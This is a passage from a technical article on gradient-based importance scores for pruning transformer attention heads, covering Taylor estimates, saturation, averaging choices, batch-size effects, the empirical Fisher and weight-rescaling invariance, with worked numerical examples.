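In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) compared the options on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They removed filters (the image-network counterpart of neurons) one at a time and ranked them by the actual change in loss. Over all layers, the first-order estimate had a rank correlation of 0.924 with this ranking. Curvature alone, as in Optimal Brain Damage, reached 0.901, and the two terms together reached 0.957. So the gradient carried information that Optimal Brain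 Damage discards, and curvature added a little more. The comparison covers only one small image network, so it can't settle the question for transformers.

The argument also implies that no removal can lower the loss, since moving in any direction from a minimum raises it. But Michel and colleagues found eight encoder heads whose removal made a significant difference in their translation model, and four of these improved the translations when removed. They measured translation quality on test data, not the training loss, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that the theory's conclusion can fail for the quantity that users care about.

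*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) defends the first-order term differently, noting that although its mean tends to zero, its mean absolute value does not. If the estimate is +0.5 on half the examples and −0.5 on the other half, the mean is 0 and the mean absolute value is 0.5. Taking the absolute value on each example, as Michel and colleagues do, stops opposite signs from cancelling, but the score then estimates the typical size of the change in loss on a single example rather than the change in average loss.

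Taking the absolute value does not help with some losses. *CoCurve* (2026) measures the damage from pruning by the KL divergence, which is zero when the pruned model's predictions match the intact model's and positive otherwise. The intact model minimizes this loss on every example, so every first-order term is zero, and so is its absolute value. Curvature is therefore needed to estimate the effects of both single removals and interactions.

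### Two redundant heads

A small case shows how far the gradient can fall short when heads duplicate each other. Two heads each add 1 to a sum $s$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-4s}\right)$$

This is the log loss for a choice between two answers whose scores differ by $4s$. With both heads present, $s = 2$, so the right answer has a probability of 99.97% and the loss is 0.0003. The table compares the estimates with the true rise in loss.

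| Removed | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0.0013 | 0.0040 | 0.018 |
| Both heads | 0.0027 | 0.013 | 0.69 |

The gradient underestimates the effect of removing one head by a factor of 13 and the effect of removing both by a factor of about 260. Both heads have a tiny mask gradient, although the model can only guess without them. Adding the second-order terms closes only part of the gap. For a single removal, the third and fourth terms of the Taylor series are about 0.0036 each, larger than the second-order term of 0.0027, so stopping after two terms leaves out most of the effect. In the earlier invented example, where either head was enough and the loss was $(1-a)(1-b)$, the interaction term gave the joint effect exactly. Whether the Hessian is sufficient depends on the shape of the loss, which nobody knows in advance.

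The errors can easily change a pruning decision. Suppose a third head, C, lowers the loss by 0.01 independently of the other two. Its mask gradient is 0.01, so the gradient ranks the redundant pair lowest, and deleting the two lowest-ranked heads raises the loss by 0.69. Removing each head on its own raises the loss by 0.018 for either head in the pair and by 0.01 for C. Pruning by that ranking deletes C and one of the pair, which raises the loss by 0.028. Recomputing the gradient between deletions would also avoid deleting both redundant heads. After one is removed, the mask gradient of the other rises from 0.0013 to 0.072, which is well above C's but still far below the 0.67 that removing it would add to the loss.

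Part of the problem is the loss. The slope of a log loss is proportional to the probability the model gives to wrong answers, so a model that is nearly certain of the right answer has small gradients everywhere. Mozer and Smolensky had the same problem with squared error, whose slope also shrinks as the output approaches its target. They trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with one exception. By their count, one unit handled 15 of the 16 input patterns and the other handled the exception. Scores computed from squared error wrongly ranked the exception unit above the rule unit, at 0.033 to 0.029. The network had learned the exception last, so most of the remaining error, and therefore most of the gradient, came from that pattern.

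Mozer and Smolensky kept squared error for training but used absolute error for scoring, because its slope doesn't shrink near the target. The scores became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception. Interpretability researchers can similarly use the logit difference. In the two-head example this is $4s$, and the gradient correctly predicts a fall of 4 from removing one head and 8 from removing both. This works here because all the nonlinearity is in the loss. It wouldn't reveal the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which change their behavior once the Name Movers are removed.

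### Saturation

A function saturates when it flattens out, so that small changes in its input hardly affect its output. The softmax in each attention head saturates. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one token's key varies, the attention weight on that token follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Suppose a late head divides its attention between two tokens, and an early head raises the score of the correct one by 6. The late head then puts a weight of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 99.8%, on that token. Without the early head, the scores are equal and the weight is 50%. But if we scale the early head's output by a multiplier, the slope of the weight with respect to that multiplier is only 0.015 at full strength. The gradient therefore predicts that removing the early head would lower the weight to 98.3%, whereas the actual drop is 34 times larger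 than predicted.

A gradient taken on the steep part of the curve, by contrast, can overestimate the effect. At a weight of 50%, the slope is 25 percentage points per unit of score. If a patch raises the score by 6, the linear estimate is a rise of 150 points, to a weight of 200%. The true rise is just under 50 points, because attention weights can't exceed 100%. Saturation can therefore make a component look negligible or several times too important, depending on which end of the change the gradient comes from.

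Saturation doesn't affect all the scores equally. A head's multiplier acts after its own softmax, so saturation causes error in the head's mask gradient only through softmaxes in later layers that depend on the head's output. Gradients at the queries, the keys and their weight matrices also have to pass through the head's own softmax, which is why Greedy-Gnorm gave such a low score to the head with sharply focused attention.

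Normalization can produce an even flatter curve. In ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues placed the multipliers either before or after batch normalization, which rescales each filter's output to a standard spread. For the first layer of each block, the rank correlation with actual removal was 0.955 with the multipliers after batch normalization and 0.275 with them before it. The correlation was probably lower in the second case because the rescaling undoes any multiplier above zero. The loss then stays constant as the multiplier falls from 1 almost to 0, and changes only when the filter's output disappears. Transformers normalize the whole residual stream instead of each head's contribution, so this affects a single head much less.

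### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

A head affects the answer directly, by writing to the residual stream that the final layer reads, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. The gradient sums the effects along all these routes. Kramár and colleagues write this sum with one term for each set of later layers that the signal could pass through. For a head in the first of 12 layers, there are $2^{11}$, or 2,048, routes. When large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, a modest error in one of them can be larger than the total.

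Let $x$ be a head's strength, 1 when intact and 0 when removed. The head adds $x$ to the score of the right answer directly, while later layers respond by subtracting $0.8x + 0.1x^2$. The total is

$$m(x) = x - (0.8x + 0.1x^2) = 0.2x - 0.1x^2$$

Removing the head lowers the score by $m(1) - m(0) = 0.1$. The slope at $x = 1$ is $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$, so the gradient predicts no effect. Its prediction is exact for the direct route, but for the indirect route it is 1.0 when the true figure is 0.9. This error of 0.1 is 11% of the indirect effect and 100% of the total effect.

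The absolute error here is only 0.1, a tenth of the head's direct effect. This matters if the other heads being compared have effects of 0.05, but hardly at all if theirs are around 1. Taking the absolute value for each example, as the mask-gradient formula does, does not prevent this error, because the routes have already cancelled within the example. Averaging over varied examples helps more. Such a close balance tends to depend on the particular prompt, according to Kramár and colleagues, so a head that the gradient misses on one prompt will often show up on others.

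## What averaging over data measures

Averaging over examples can also give a head a low score even when its slopes are large, because slopes with opposite signs cancel. Michel and colleagues prevent this by taking the absolute value before averaging. They call this step "crucial", but they explain why in only one sentence and don't compare it with a signed version. Whether the signed or absolute version is better depends on what the score is meant to predict.

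### Signed and absolute averages

Take two heads and two examples, with these slopes of the loss at each head's multiplier:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on example 1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Slope on example 2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Mean of the absolute values | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.1 |

To first order, removing a head changes the loss by the negative of the slope. Removing head A lowers the loss by 0.4 on the first example and raises it by 0.4 on the second, so the average loss doesn't change. Removing head B lowers the loss by 0.1 on both examples, and therefore on average. The mean absolute value of the slopes estimates the typical effect on a single example, and by that measure A matters four times as much as B. Estimating the effect on the average loss requires the signed mean, because the average loss has a slope equal to the mean of the per-example slopes.

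The signed mean is never larger in size than the mean absolute value. A head with a low absolute score therefore also has a small first-order effect on the average loss, while a head with a high score may or may not have a large one. This makes pruning by absolute score cautious, since it usually errs by keeping a head that could be removed without raising the average loss. It can still remove the wrong head. If B's slopes were both −0.1, its absolute score would still be 0.1 and pruning would still remove it first. Removing B would then raise the average loss by 0.1, while removing A would leave it unchanged.

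There is reason to prefer the absolute score if a pruned model should give the same answers as the original on every input, and the signed score if only average loss matters. Taking the absolute value is a convention, since no theorem shows which of these aims is right.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect, but their gradient estimate takes the absolute value of each effect before averaging. If head A's slopes were exact, its true contribution would be 0 and its estimate 0.4. This mismatch does little harm because they use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first, so an overestimate leads to just one extra test. An underestimate would be worse, since the component may never get tested.

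In their 2016 paper on image networks, Molchanov and colleagues report that pruning by the absolute change in loss gave better accuracy than pruning by the signed change. They define the absolute change as the size of the change over the whole dataset, so Head A would score 0. Their result favors ignoring whether the average loss rises or falls, but not necessarily taking absolute values example by example, as Michel and colleagues do.

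The same paper works out what the absolute score measures once training has brought the mean slope to zero. If the slopes $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}|y| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

The score then measures how widely the head's effect varies between examples. The factor of 0.8 comes from assuming that slopes are normally distributed, which is wrong for heads that matter on only a few examples. Suppose a head has a slope of +1 on one example in 200, −1 on another one in 200, and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.1, but its mean absolute slope is only 0.01. A head with normally distributed slopes and the same standard deviation would score 0.08. Averaging squares instead of absolute values would rate the two heads equally, so the choice of average matters for heads that are specialized and rarely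 active.

Taking absolute values prevents slopes from cancelling only if the program keeps them separate until that step. A language model's loss on a text is usually an average over its tokens, so slopes from different tokens partly cancel before the program takes the absolute value for that text. JadAllah and colleagues sum over each mini-batch before taking absolute values, so slopes from different examples can cancel too.

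### The size of a batch gradient

For gradient norms, we can calculate exactly how much cancels within a batch. Let $g_i$ be the gradient on example $i$, $G$ the mean gradient over all the data, and $e_i = g_i - G$ the deviation of one example from that mean. The gradient of a batch of $B$ examples is $G$ plus the average deviation, so its squared norm is

$$\|g_B\|^2 = \|G\|^2 + \frac{2}{B}\sum_i G\cdot e_i + \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} e_i\cdot e_j$$

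Now average over random batches. The middle term disappears because the deviations average to zero. In the last term, the products of two different examples disappear as well, because the examples are independent. That leaves $B$ terms, each equal on average to the total variance of the gradient, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, which is the sum of the variances of its entries:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_B\|^2 = \|G\|^2 + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

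McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) use this identity to choose training batch sizes in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. The identity is exact for examples drawn independently. McCandlish et al. note that when examples are drawn without replacement from a dataset of $D$ examples, the variance scales with $1/B - 1/D$ instead, so it vanishes once the batch contains the whole dataset.

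The two terms depend differently on the batch size $B$, so changing $B$ can change which of two heads ranks higher. Suppose head C has a squared mean gradient of 0.01 and a variance of 1, while head D has a squared mean gradient of 0.09 and a variance of 0.25.

| Batch size | Expected squared norm, C | Expected squared norm, D | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.34 | C |
| 9 | 0.121 | 0.118 | C |
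| 10 | 0.110 | 0.115 | D |
| 64 | 0.026 | 0.094 | D |

Head C has large gradients that mostly cancel across examples, and head D has smaller ones that point in similar directions. The score mostly reflects the size of individual gradients when each batch has one example, and only the gradient of the average loss when batches are very large. The same identity holds for the mask gradient, which is a single number, so batch size also determines whether that score is closer to the effect on a typical example or the effect on the average loss.

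The order can reverse only if the ratio of variance to squared mean differs between heads. Here the ratios are 100 and 2.8. If they were equal, changing the batch size would multiply every head's score by the same factor. In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) tracked the ratio in a 111-million-parameter language model and found that its values for different types of layer changed together during training. This might make reversals between layers less common, but they didn't compare individual heads.

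In language models, the variance term usually dominates unless the batch is very large. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the ratio over more than 400 training runs. For language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, it reached about a million tokens. At that ratio, if a batch has 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each (65,536 tokens), only about 6% of the expected squared norm of its gradient comes from the mean gradient, and the rest comes from variance. These figures are for the whole model's gradient, and they depend on how the model was trained. In one comparison, raising the learning rate 8- or 16-fold changed the measured ratio by nearly a factor of ten.

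Averaging over many batches doesn't remove the variance term. Ye averages the norms of 50 batches of 64 sequences. The 50 batches make the average more precise, but each norm still includes the variance left over among 64 sequences. To reduce it, Ye would have to average the 50 gradients first and take the norm afterwards, as if they were one batch of 3,200. (The identity is exact for squared norms. A plain average of norms, like Ye's, also depends on how much the norm varies from batch to batch.)

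Measuring the squared norm at two batch sizes separates the two terms:

$$\|G\|^2 \approx \frac{B_2\|g_{B_2}\|^2 - B_1\|g_{B_1}\|^2}{B_2 - B_1}, \qquad \text{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{\|g_{B_1}\|^2 - \|g_{B_2}\|^2}{1/B_1 - 1/B_2}$$

For head C at batch sizes 1 and 64, the first formula gives (64 × 0.0256 − 1.01)/63 = 0.01 and the second gives 1, both correct. Real measurements are noisy, so the first estimate can be negative. Gray and colleagues found in simulations that the estimates are most certain when the smaller batch is a single example, and that the size of the larger batch makes no difference. They also describe how to obtain every example's gradient norm during an ordinary backward pass, without processing the examples one by one.

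### Squared gradients and curvature

Many pruning methods substitute the mean squared gradient for the curvature in the second-order estimate. The justification comes from the Fisher information, a quantity from statistics that measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to a change in a parameter. To compute it for a head's multiplier $\xi$, we take an input, draw an answer $y$ from the model's own probabilities $p(y)$, and square the slope of $\log p(y)$. Averaged over such draws, the squared slope equals a second derivative:

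$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial \xi}\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\frac{\partial^2 \log p(y)}{\partial \xi^2}\right]$$

The proof starts with the chain rule, which gives $-(\log p)'' = \left((\log p)'\right)^2 - p''/p$. Averaging $p''/p$ over answers drawn from $p$ gives the sum of $p''$ over all possible answers, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

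The right-hand side is the curvature the log loss would have if the correct answers followed the model's probabilities. It matches the curvature of the loss on actual data in two cases, when the model's probabilities match the true ones and when the model fits the data perfectly. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) describe both cases in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* and prove a bound on the error for a near-perfect fit.

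Programs usually take the gradient for the label in the dataset instead of an answer sampled from the model. This gives the empirical Fisher, which Kwon and colleagues use to score heads by their mean squared mask gradient. Kunstner and colleagues object that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher isn't an estimate of the Fisher information, because the labels don't come from the model. When the model fits every label closely, all the squared gradients go to zero, but the curvature generally doesn't.

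Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one probability $p$. Let $z$ be the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. The slope of the loss in $z$ is $-(1-p)$, so the squared slope is $(1-p)^2$, but the curvature is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$ these are 0.0001 and 0.0099, so the empirical version is 99 times too small. It would be correct if the model were wrong as often as its probabilities imply. Out of 100 such examples, the model would then get 99 right, with a squared slope of 0.0001 each, and one wrong, with a squared slope of 0.98. The mean would be 0.0099, which equals the curvature. On training data that the model has memorized, it gets all 100 right, so the mean stays at 0.0001.

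The factor depends on how confident the model is, so it can change a ranking, whereas a constant factor of 99 would not. Suppose head E adds 1 to the score gap on a hard example, where $p = 0.6$, and head F adds 6 on an easy one, where $p = 0.99$. Each head has no effect on the other example.

| Averaged over the two examples | Head E | Head F |
|---|---|---|
| Squared slope, observed answers | 0.08 | 0.002 |
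| Squared slope, answers drawn from the model | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| True rise in loss after removal | 0.26 | 0.81 |

Importance scores computed with observed answers make head F look almost useless, although removing it does three times as much damage as removing head E. Sampling the answers from the model ranks the two heads correctly but still underestimates the effect of removing each.

The empirical Fisher works when the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data for the model's size. Kunstner and colleagues argue that these conditions rarely hold in machine learning, and high accuracy doesn't show that they hold. In their logistic regression examples, the approximation was good for a model with 73% accuracy and bad for others with at least 85%, because the more accurate models rested on a false assumption about the data.

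Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, found that gradients on individual examples did not vanish in the trained networks they examined, contrary to the claim that squared gradients must disappear after training. In small image classifiers, the empirical Fisher and the true Hessian looked alike in structure and differed mainly in scale, and about a hundred examples were enough to see the resemblance. However, the comparison was visual and covered networks much smaller than a transformer. Ranking heads by the empirical Fisher also requires the difference in scale to be about the same for every head.

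*An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) shows that training methods that divide by the empirical Fisher give examples with small gradients too much influence on the update. This part of the objection matters less for importance scores, which don't involve the division and are instead biased towards examples that the model fits badly.

Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured the shortcut's practical effect by comparing several versions of the Fisher in a method that protects important weights while a network learns new tasks. On a series of image tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.8% with one answer drawn from the model per example, 83.3% with the observed answers, and 69.5% with no protection. The first three figures each have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the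 exact Fisher's advantage is modest and somewhat uncertain. On an easier series, all the versions reached about 99%. Any of them may therefore be good enough for protecting weights, but the experiment doesn't test how well they rank heads for removal.

*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the empirical Fisher remains the usual choice for measuring importance because it takes less computation. Kunstner and colleagues dispute that reason, since drawing one answer per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher information with the same number of backward passes. They suspect that people avoid this estimate mainly because software libraries don't make it convenient.

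Drawing answers from the model also avoids the batch-size problem. For any input, the gradient averaged over these answers is zero, so the $\|G\|^2$ term in the batch identity disappears and only the variance remains. Multiplying the squared batch gradient by $B$ then gives the right expected value at any batch size. With observed answers, the same calculation gives $B\|G\|^2 + \text{tr}(\Sigma)$, which changes with the batch size. Van de Ven found that two popular continual learning libraries square the gradients of whole batches of observed answers. In his test, doing this with batches of 128 reached about the same best accuracy as squaring each example's gradient, but it needed a setting orders of magnitude larger.

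The mean squared gradient also has an interpretation that doesn't depend on curvature. Kunstner and colleagues point out that it equals the variance of the gradient plus the square of its mean, and suggest that the name "empirical Fisher" may be a historical mistake. Kwon and colleagues' score is therefore the average over examples of the squared first-order effect of removing a head. It differs from Michel and colleagues' score only in using squares instead of absolute values, even though Kwon and colleagues derived it by assuming that the first-order term of the average loss is zero. This first-order interpretation holds for any labels, unlike the curvature interpretation, which requires the conditions above.

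### Training data and held-out data

If a model has memorized a training example and gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, its gradient on that example is typically hundreds of times smaller than on a new example where that probability is 0.6. Shrinking every training gradient by the same factor would not change the ranking of heads, but in practice the gradients shrink less on examples that are harder to fit, so those examples dominate the score. Heads that the model uses on well-learned examples then look unimportant, as head F did.

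Held-out data reduce this problem, because the model's weights were not fitted to them. They also give an unbiased estimate of the mean gradient on new text from the same source. Training data don't, because training has pushed the mean gradient on those examples towards zero. Both points are standard statistics, but scores from held-out data may still not rank heads better, because a confident model also has small gradients on new examples and the first-order estimate can be wrong on any data.

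How much the choice matters should depend on how closely the model fits its training set. The worst case is a model trained for dozens of passes over a small dataset. A large language model trained on most of its text only once or twice has had less chance to memorize it. Ye's sorting models are at the opposite extreme. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and scored them on lists of eight to eleven, at a length where the model still made many mistakes, so vanishing gradients can't explain the mismatches with ablation that he reports.

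Scoring on training data is still common. Kwon and colleagues argue that they run little risk of overfitting to their small training sample because they are choosing only about 37,000 multipliers, compared with the model's 110 million weights. This argument addresses overfitting, but not the problem that gradients are small on examples the model has already fitted.

Selecting heads by their measured effects causes a separate problem. Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads has any real effect, and that measuring the effect of each removal adds random noise to the loss with a standard deviation of 0.01. The head that looks best to remove will then appear to lower the loss by about 0.026, but the expected improvement on fresh data is zero. Choosing heads and testing the pruned model on the same data therefore makes pruning look better than it is, even if that data was held out from training.

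JadAllah and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring on 70% of each dataset and testing on a separate 10%. Michel and colleagues checked for it by picking the best head in each layer on one dataset, then testing the model on another dataset with only that head kept in the layer. Keeping a single head made no statistically significant difference in half the layers of their translation model and in all the layers of BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

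## How gradient norms change when the weights are rewritten but the model is not

Many different sets of weights make a transformer compute exactly the same function, but a head's raw gradient norm differs from one set to the next, even with the loss and the data fixed. Kim proves that the heads can be put in any order by raw gradient norm by choosing among these equivalent sets. The mask gradient and several other scores don't have this problem.

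### Two ways to rewrite a head

Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix changes no prediction, because the head uses only their product. Any positive number $c$ works in place of 2, and the value and output matrices allow the same trade:

$$(W_Q,\, W_K) \to (cW_Q,\, W_K/c), \qquad (W_V,\, W_O) \to (cW_V,\, W_O/c)$$

Each head can have its own $c$. Any biases on the queries, keys or values have to be scaled along with their matrices.

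The gradients change in the opposite direction to the weights. Once $W_Q$ has doubled, adding 0.01 to one of its entries is half as large a relative change, so it has half the effect on the loss and the gradient for that entry halves. In general, multiplying $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing $W_K$ by $c$ divides the gradient norm at $W_Q$ by $c$ and multiplies the gradient norm at $W_K$ by $c$.

In a basic attention head, we can do more than scale the queries: we can mix their dimensions in any invertible way and undo the mixing in the keys. Two features of recent models restrict this mixing: rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, and grouped-query attention. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $HD^2$ free parameters per layer for $H$ basic heads of width $D$, but only $GD$ for a layer that has both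 features and $G$ groups. With 32 heads of width 64, a basic layer has 131,072 free parameters, while a layer with both features and four groups has 256. Scaling by a single number $c$ still works with both features, but all the heads in a group must share the same $c$.

Some MLP blocks can be rewritten too. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists those with ReLU or SwiGLU units, the latter used in Llama-style models. Blocks with GELU units, as in GPT-2, can't be rewritten this way because doubling a GELU's input doesn't double its output.

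### Two heads that swap places

We can use the two one-number heads from the earlier example to show that rewriting the weights can change the heads' ranking. We rewrite head B's value and output weights with $c = 2$ and leave head A unchanged. The gradients below are absolute values.

| | $W_V$ | $W_O$ | Head's output | Gradient at $W_V$ | Gradient at $W_O$ | Raw norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
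| Head A | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Head B, original | 0.25 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 2.49 |
| Head B, rewritten | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 1.38 |

Head B produces the same output in both versions, but pruning the head with the lowest raw norm would remove head A from the original model and head B from the rewritten one.

### Why any ranking is possible

Let $a_h$ be the squared gradient norm at the matrix we multiply by $c$, and $b_h$ the squared norm at its partner. The squared norm over both matrices is then

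$$S_h(c)^2 = \frac{a_h}{c^2} + b_h c^2$$

If neither gradient is zero, this grows without limit as $c$ becomes very large or very small. Its minimum is $2\sqrt{a_h b_h}$, and it takes every value above that because it changes continuously with $c$.

Kim's theorem follows. Each head has a minimum norm, and $T$ can be any number above all of these minimums. Choosing $c$ separately for each head can then give the heads norms $T+1$, $T+2$, $T+3$ and so on, in any order, without changing any prediction. A rule that prunes the $k$ heads with the lowest norms can therefore be made to prune any $k$ heads. The theorem requires that the heads can be scaled independently, so with grouped-query attention it applies to whole groups.

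Ye's score is a norm over $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the argument applies to it. Averaging the norm over batches does not change this, because the average also grows without limit at both ends.

Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads. No prediction changed, and the largest change in any output score was 0.0000076, which is rounding error.

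The theorem shows that different weights can compute the same function but give different rankings. The ranking in an ordinary trained model may still not be arbitrary, because training may leave the matrices in roughly comparable proportions.

### The audits

Kim then tested how much rescaling changes which heads people would select. Each of the 66 audits covered one layer of a 12-head model (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA) fine-tuned on a sentence classification task. Kim rescaled either the query-key or the value-output pairs, using a fixed list of scales from 0.125 to 10, and checked that no prediction changed. Kim computed the gradient norms from 128 validation examples, using only the two rescaled matrices.

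Across audits, the three highest-ranked heads before and after rescaling had a median overlap of one head, the same as the median for two random choices of three heads out of 12. The full rankings were more similar than this suggests. In a separate set of 324 audits on DistilBERT, using the same range of scales, the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling averaged 0.55.

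Another 14 audits rescaled every layer, ranked all the heads in the model and removed the lowest 15%. The largest accuracy gap between the original and rescaled versions was in an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews with 95.18% accuracy when intact. Each version lost 22 heads, 18 of which were the same. Accuracy fell to 50.92%, about chance, with the original weights and to 94.84% with the rescaled weights. Pruning by the original ranking removed all 12 heads in the final layer, while pruning by the rescaled ranking left two of them in place.

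The failure occurred with the weights as downloaded, and the arbitrary rescaling happened to avoid it. The rescaling therefore changed the outcome greatly without changing what the model computes, but this result doesn't show that rescaling makes a good ranking bad.

The median overlap was again one third in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and an image classifier, and it was one half in TinyLlama, which uses grouped-query attention. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, pruning based on the original weights and pruning based on the rescaled weights would remove entirely different sets of three heads. Removing the set chosen with the original weights raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 46.75 to 46.92, while removing the set chosen with the rescaled weights raised it to 50.09.

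### How unequal the weights are in practice

Scales of 0.125 and 10 are far outside the range Kim found in eight public checkpoints (saved trained models), seven for text and one for images. Making the two matrices of every pair equal in norm required scales between 0.918 and 1.055 for queries and keys, and between 0.837 and 1.077 for values and outputs. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs left the summary figures for the imbalance unchanged to three decimal places. A theoretical reason is that under idealized gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between the two squared norms stays constant, so pairs that start out balanced remain close to balanced.

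Multiplying one matrix by 0.837 and dividing the other by the same number changes their joint gradient norm by at most 20% in either direction. Balancing a checkpoint can therefore reverse the order of two heads only if the larger norm was less than about 1.43 times the smaller, so a head at the top of a widely spread ranking can't fall to the bottom.

Milder rescaling changed fewer selections. In the 324 DistilBERT audits, the mean overlap of the top three was 0.512 with scales from 0.125 to 10, 0.605 with scales from 0.25 to 4, and 0.787 with scales from 0.5 to 2. The effect on accuracy was less regular. With the mildest scales, a RoBERTa model that detects paraphrases lost 22 heads in each version, 17 of them the same, and the two versions differed in accuracy by 17.89 percentage points. With the widest scales, the gap was 19.85 points. For a RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews,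 the gap stayed below one point at every range of scales.

Even the mildest of these tests creates a much larger imbalance than the eight checkpoints have. Kim made a more direct comparison by pruning the paraphrase model in four rounds, once with its original weights and once after balancing them, and recomputing the gradients each round. After the 28 lowest-ranked heads were removed, accuracy was 89.22% with the original weights and 88.24% with the balanced ones. Removing the highest-ranked heads instead gave 68.63% in both cases. The natural imbalance seems to have mattered little for this model, although similar accuracies don't prove that the same heads were removed.

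Recomputing did not protect against larger imbalances. With the widest scales, removing the highest-ranked heads over the same four rounds left accuracy at 82.11%, 13.48 points above the result for the original weights.

Larger imbalances arise in ordinary training. Kim's other paper reports that the query and key norms in Pythia 410M, a language model, came to differ by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers. Balancing a pair with that ratio takes a scale of $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.4, which is larger than the scale used in the mildest audits. The eight balanced checkpoints include no generative language model, so they are weak evidence that the check is unnecessary for such models.

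Engineers also rescale weights on purpose. Some methods of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, first shift scale from one matrix to its partner so that the numbers are easier to round. This rescaling affects which heads are removed if the model is later pruned by gradient norm. Kim's audits use invented scales instead of the output of such tools, so they don't measure how often the choice of heads changes in practice.

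### Which scores are unaffected

Neither rewriting changes the head's full-width output or anything after it, so the mask gradient stays the same. Weight-gradient products are also unchanged, because the weight grows by the factor $c$ while its gradient shrinks by the same factor. In the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage, the squared weight changes by $c^2$ and the curvature by $1/c^2$, so their product stays the same. Ablating or patching a head's output measures the resulting change in the model's behavior, so the result is the same under either rewriting.

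| Score | Scaling $W_Q$ by $c$ and $W_K$ by $1/c$ | Scaling $W_V$ by $c$ and $W_O$ by $1/c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mask gradient, or activation-gradient product | unchanged | unchanged |
| Weight-gradient product | unchanged | unchanged |
| Optimal Brain Damage saliency | unchanged | unchanged |
| Ablation or patching of the head's output | unchanged | unchanged |
| Raw gradient norm of $W_V$ and $W_O$ | unchanged | changes |
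| Squared gradient of $W_V$ only | unchanged | divided by $c^2$ |
| Squared gradient of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ | changes | changes |
| Greedy-Gnorm | unchanged | divided by $c$ |

Kim's results are therefore not evidence against Michel and colleagues' score, and Kim states that mask scores differ from the norms in the audits.

In Guo and Sheridan's Greedy-Gnorm product, the factors $1/c$ and $c$ from the query and key norms cancel, but the factor from the value norm remains because the formula leaves out $W_O$. In the two-head example, Greedy-Gnorm gives head A 0.068 and head B 0.034. Dividing B's value weight by four and multiplying its output weight by four raises B's score to 0.135, which reverses the order. Since every head can have its own $c$, rescaling can also produce any Greedy-Gnorm ranking. Including the gradient norm of $W_O$ as a fourth factor would cancel the scaling.

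Importance scores that don't use gradients can also change when the weights are rewritten. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, pruned a trained ResNet-18 by weight size. When they randomly rescaled the network before pruning, without changing its function, the method removed different weights and test accuracy dropped sharply.

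Mixing dimensions affects the scores differently from scaling. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the value dimensions of each head and reverses the rotation in the output matrix, again to make quantization easier. A rotation leaves the raw gradient norm unchanged, but it can change a weight-gradient score that takes the absolute value of each product before summing. If the weights (3, 4) with gradient (4, −3) from the earlier example are value weights, the absolute values of the two products sum to 24. A rotation that turns the weights into (5, 0) turns the gradient into (0, −5), so the score drops to 0 although the model is the same. Invertible mixing does not change the signed sum over a whole matrix or the mask gradient.

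### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use one of the unaffected scores. For people who want to keep gradient norms, Kim proposes multiplying each matrix's gradient norm by the norm of the matrix itself and then combining the results:

$$I_h = \sqrt{\sum_{p} \|W_p\|^2\,\|\nabla_{W_p}\mathcal{L}\|^2}$$

The score sums $\|w\|\,\|g\|$ over the head's matrices and needs no extra backward pass. Its top three heads were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. Each product is the upper bound in the earlier inequality $|w\cdot g| \le \|w\|\,\|g\|$, so it can be large even when the first-order estimate is small.

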